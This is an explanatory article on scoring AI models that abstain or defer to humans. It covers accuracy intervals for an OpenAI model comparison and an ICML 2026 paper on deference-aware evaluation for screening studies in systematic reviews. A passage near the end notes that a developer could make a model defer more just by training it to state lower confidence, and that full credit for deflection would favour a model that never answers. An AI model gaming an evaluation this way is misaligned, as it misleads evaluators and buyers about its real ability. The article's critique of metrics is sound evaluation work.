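The intervals for OpenAI's models assume that the company used all 4,326 questions. On the same assumption, o4-mini's 2-point lead in accuracy has a margin of about ±1.8 points, without accounting for both models answering the same questions. Since OpenAI rounded its figures, the unrounded lead could be from 1 to 3 points, so it may be due to chance. The 49-point drop in wrong answers is far too large to be chance.

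In the second pair, Fable 5.1 is more accurate than Carbon, but the forced-answer row doesn't show which model knows more. Carbon would match Fable 5.1's current accuracy if it correctly answered about a quarter of the questions it deflected or partly answered.

An evaluator that already has the labels can publish the counts and the scores at several penalties with little extra work. Rerunning older models costs money and becomes impossible once their developers withdraw them, which is a good reason to store every response. Forcing a cautious model to answer takes extra requests. An evaluator could publish results for each question and still keep the test private by releasing the labels under question numbers, without the text. Readers could then calculate paired intervals.

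### A proposed standard for systems that defer to people

*Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also proposes a minimum reporting standard, for systems that can pass a case to a person. The standard is meant to inform procurement and regulation as well as research. The paper makes the same criticism of ordinary scores, that they treat a confident wrong answer and an uncertain one alike. It proposes counting appropriate deferral as correct, so that only confident errors are failures.

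The researchers tested six leading models on 2,729 published studies from five datasets. The models had to screen the studies for systematic reviews by deciding which were relevant to a medical or scientific question. Reviewers usually care most about recall, the share of relevant studies that the screener keeps, because a study dropped at this stage may never be seen again. The model with the best recall achieved it by confidently including too many studies. It almost never deferred and had the highest rate of confident errors. It was among the weakest on the new measures, and the best-calibrated model came first on all of them, whatever confidence threshold the researchers used.

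This is the same kind of reversal as in OpenAI's comparison, in a task where the harm from overconfidence is easy to see. The paper uses the full set of cases as the denominator for both the ordinary and the new measure, so the difference between them shows how much credit comes from deferring. This avoids the shrinking denominator of the hallucination rate, which is an advantage when comparing generations.

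Full credit for deferral is harder to justify as a headline score for question answering. If every deflection counted as appropriate, the score would be (c + a)/n, or one minus the wrong-answer share. Settings A, B and C would score 50%, 80% and 95%, and a system that always deflects would score 100%. A right answer would never earn more than a deflection, so the score would give no reason to answer unless the model was certain. Preventing this requires a definition of "appropriate" that doesn't rely on low stated confidence alone, because a developer could make a model defer more just by training it to state lower confidence.

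Deferring a case to a person also uses that person's time. Setting C would send 65 of every 100 cases to a human reviewer, and setting B only 35. A buyer comparing two generations of such a system would need to know the share of cases deferred, the system's error rate, and the reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases, since reviewers can also make mistakes.
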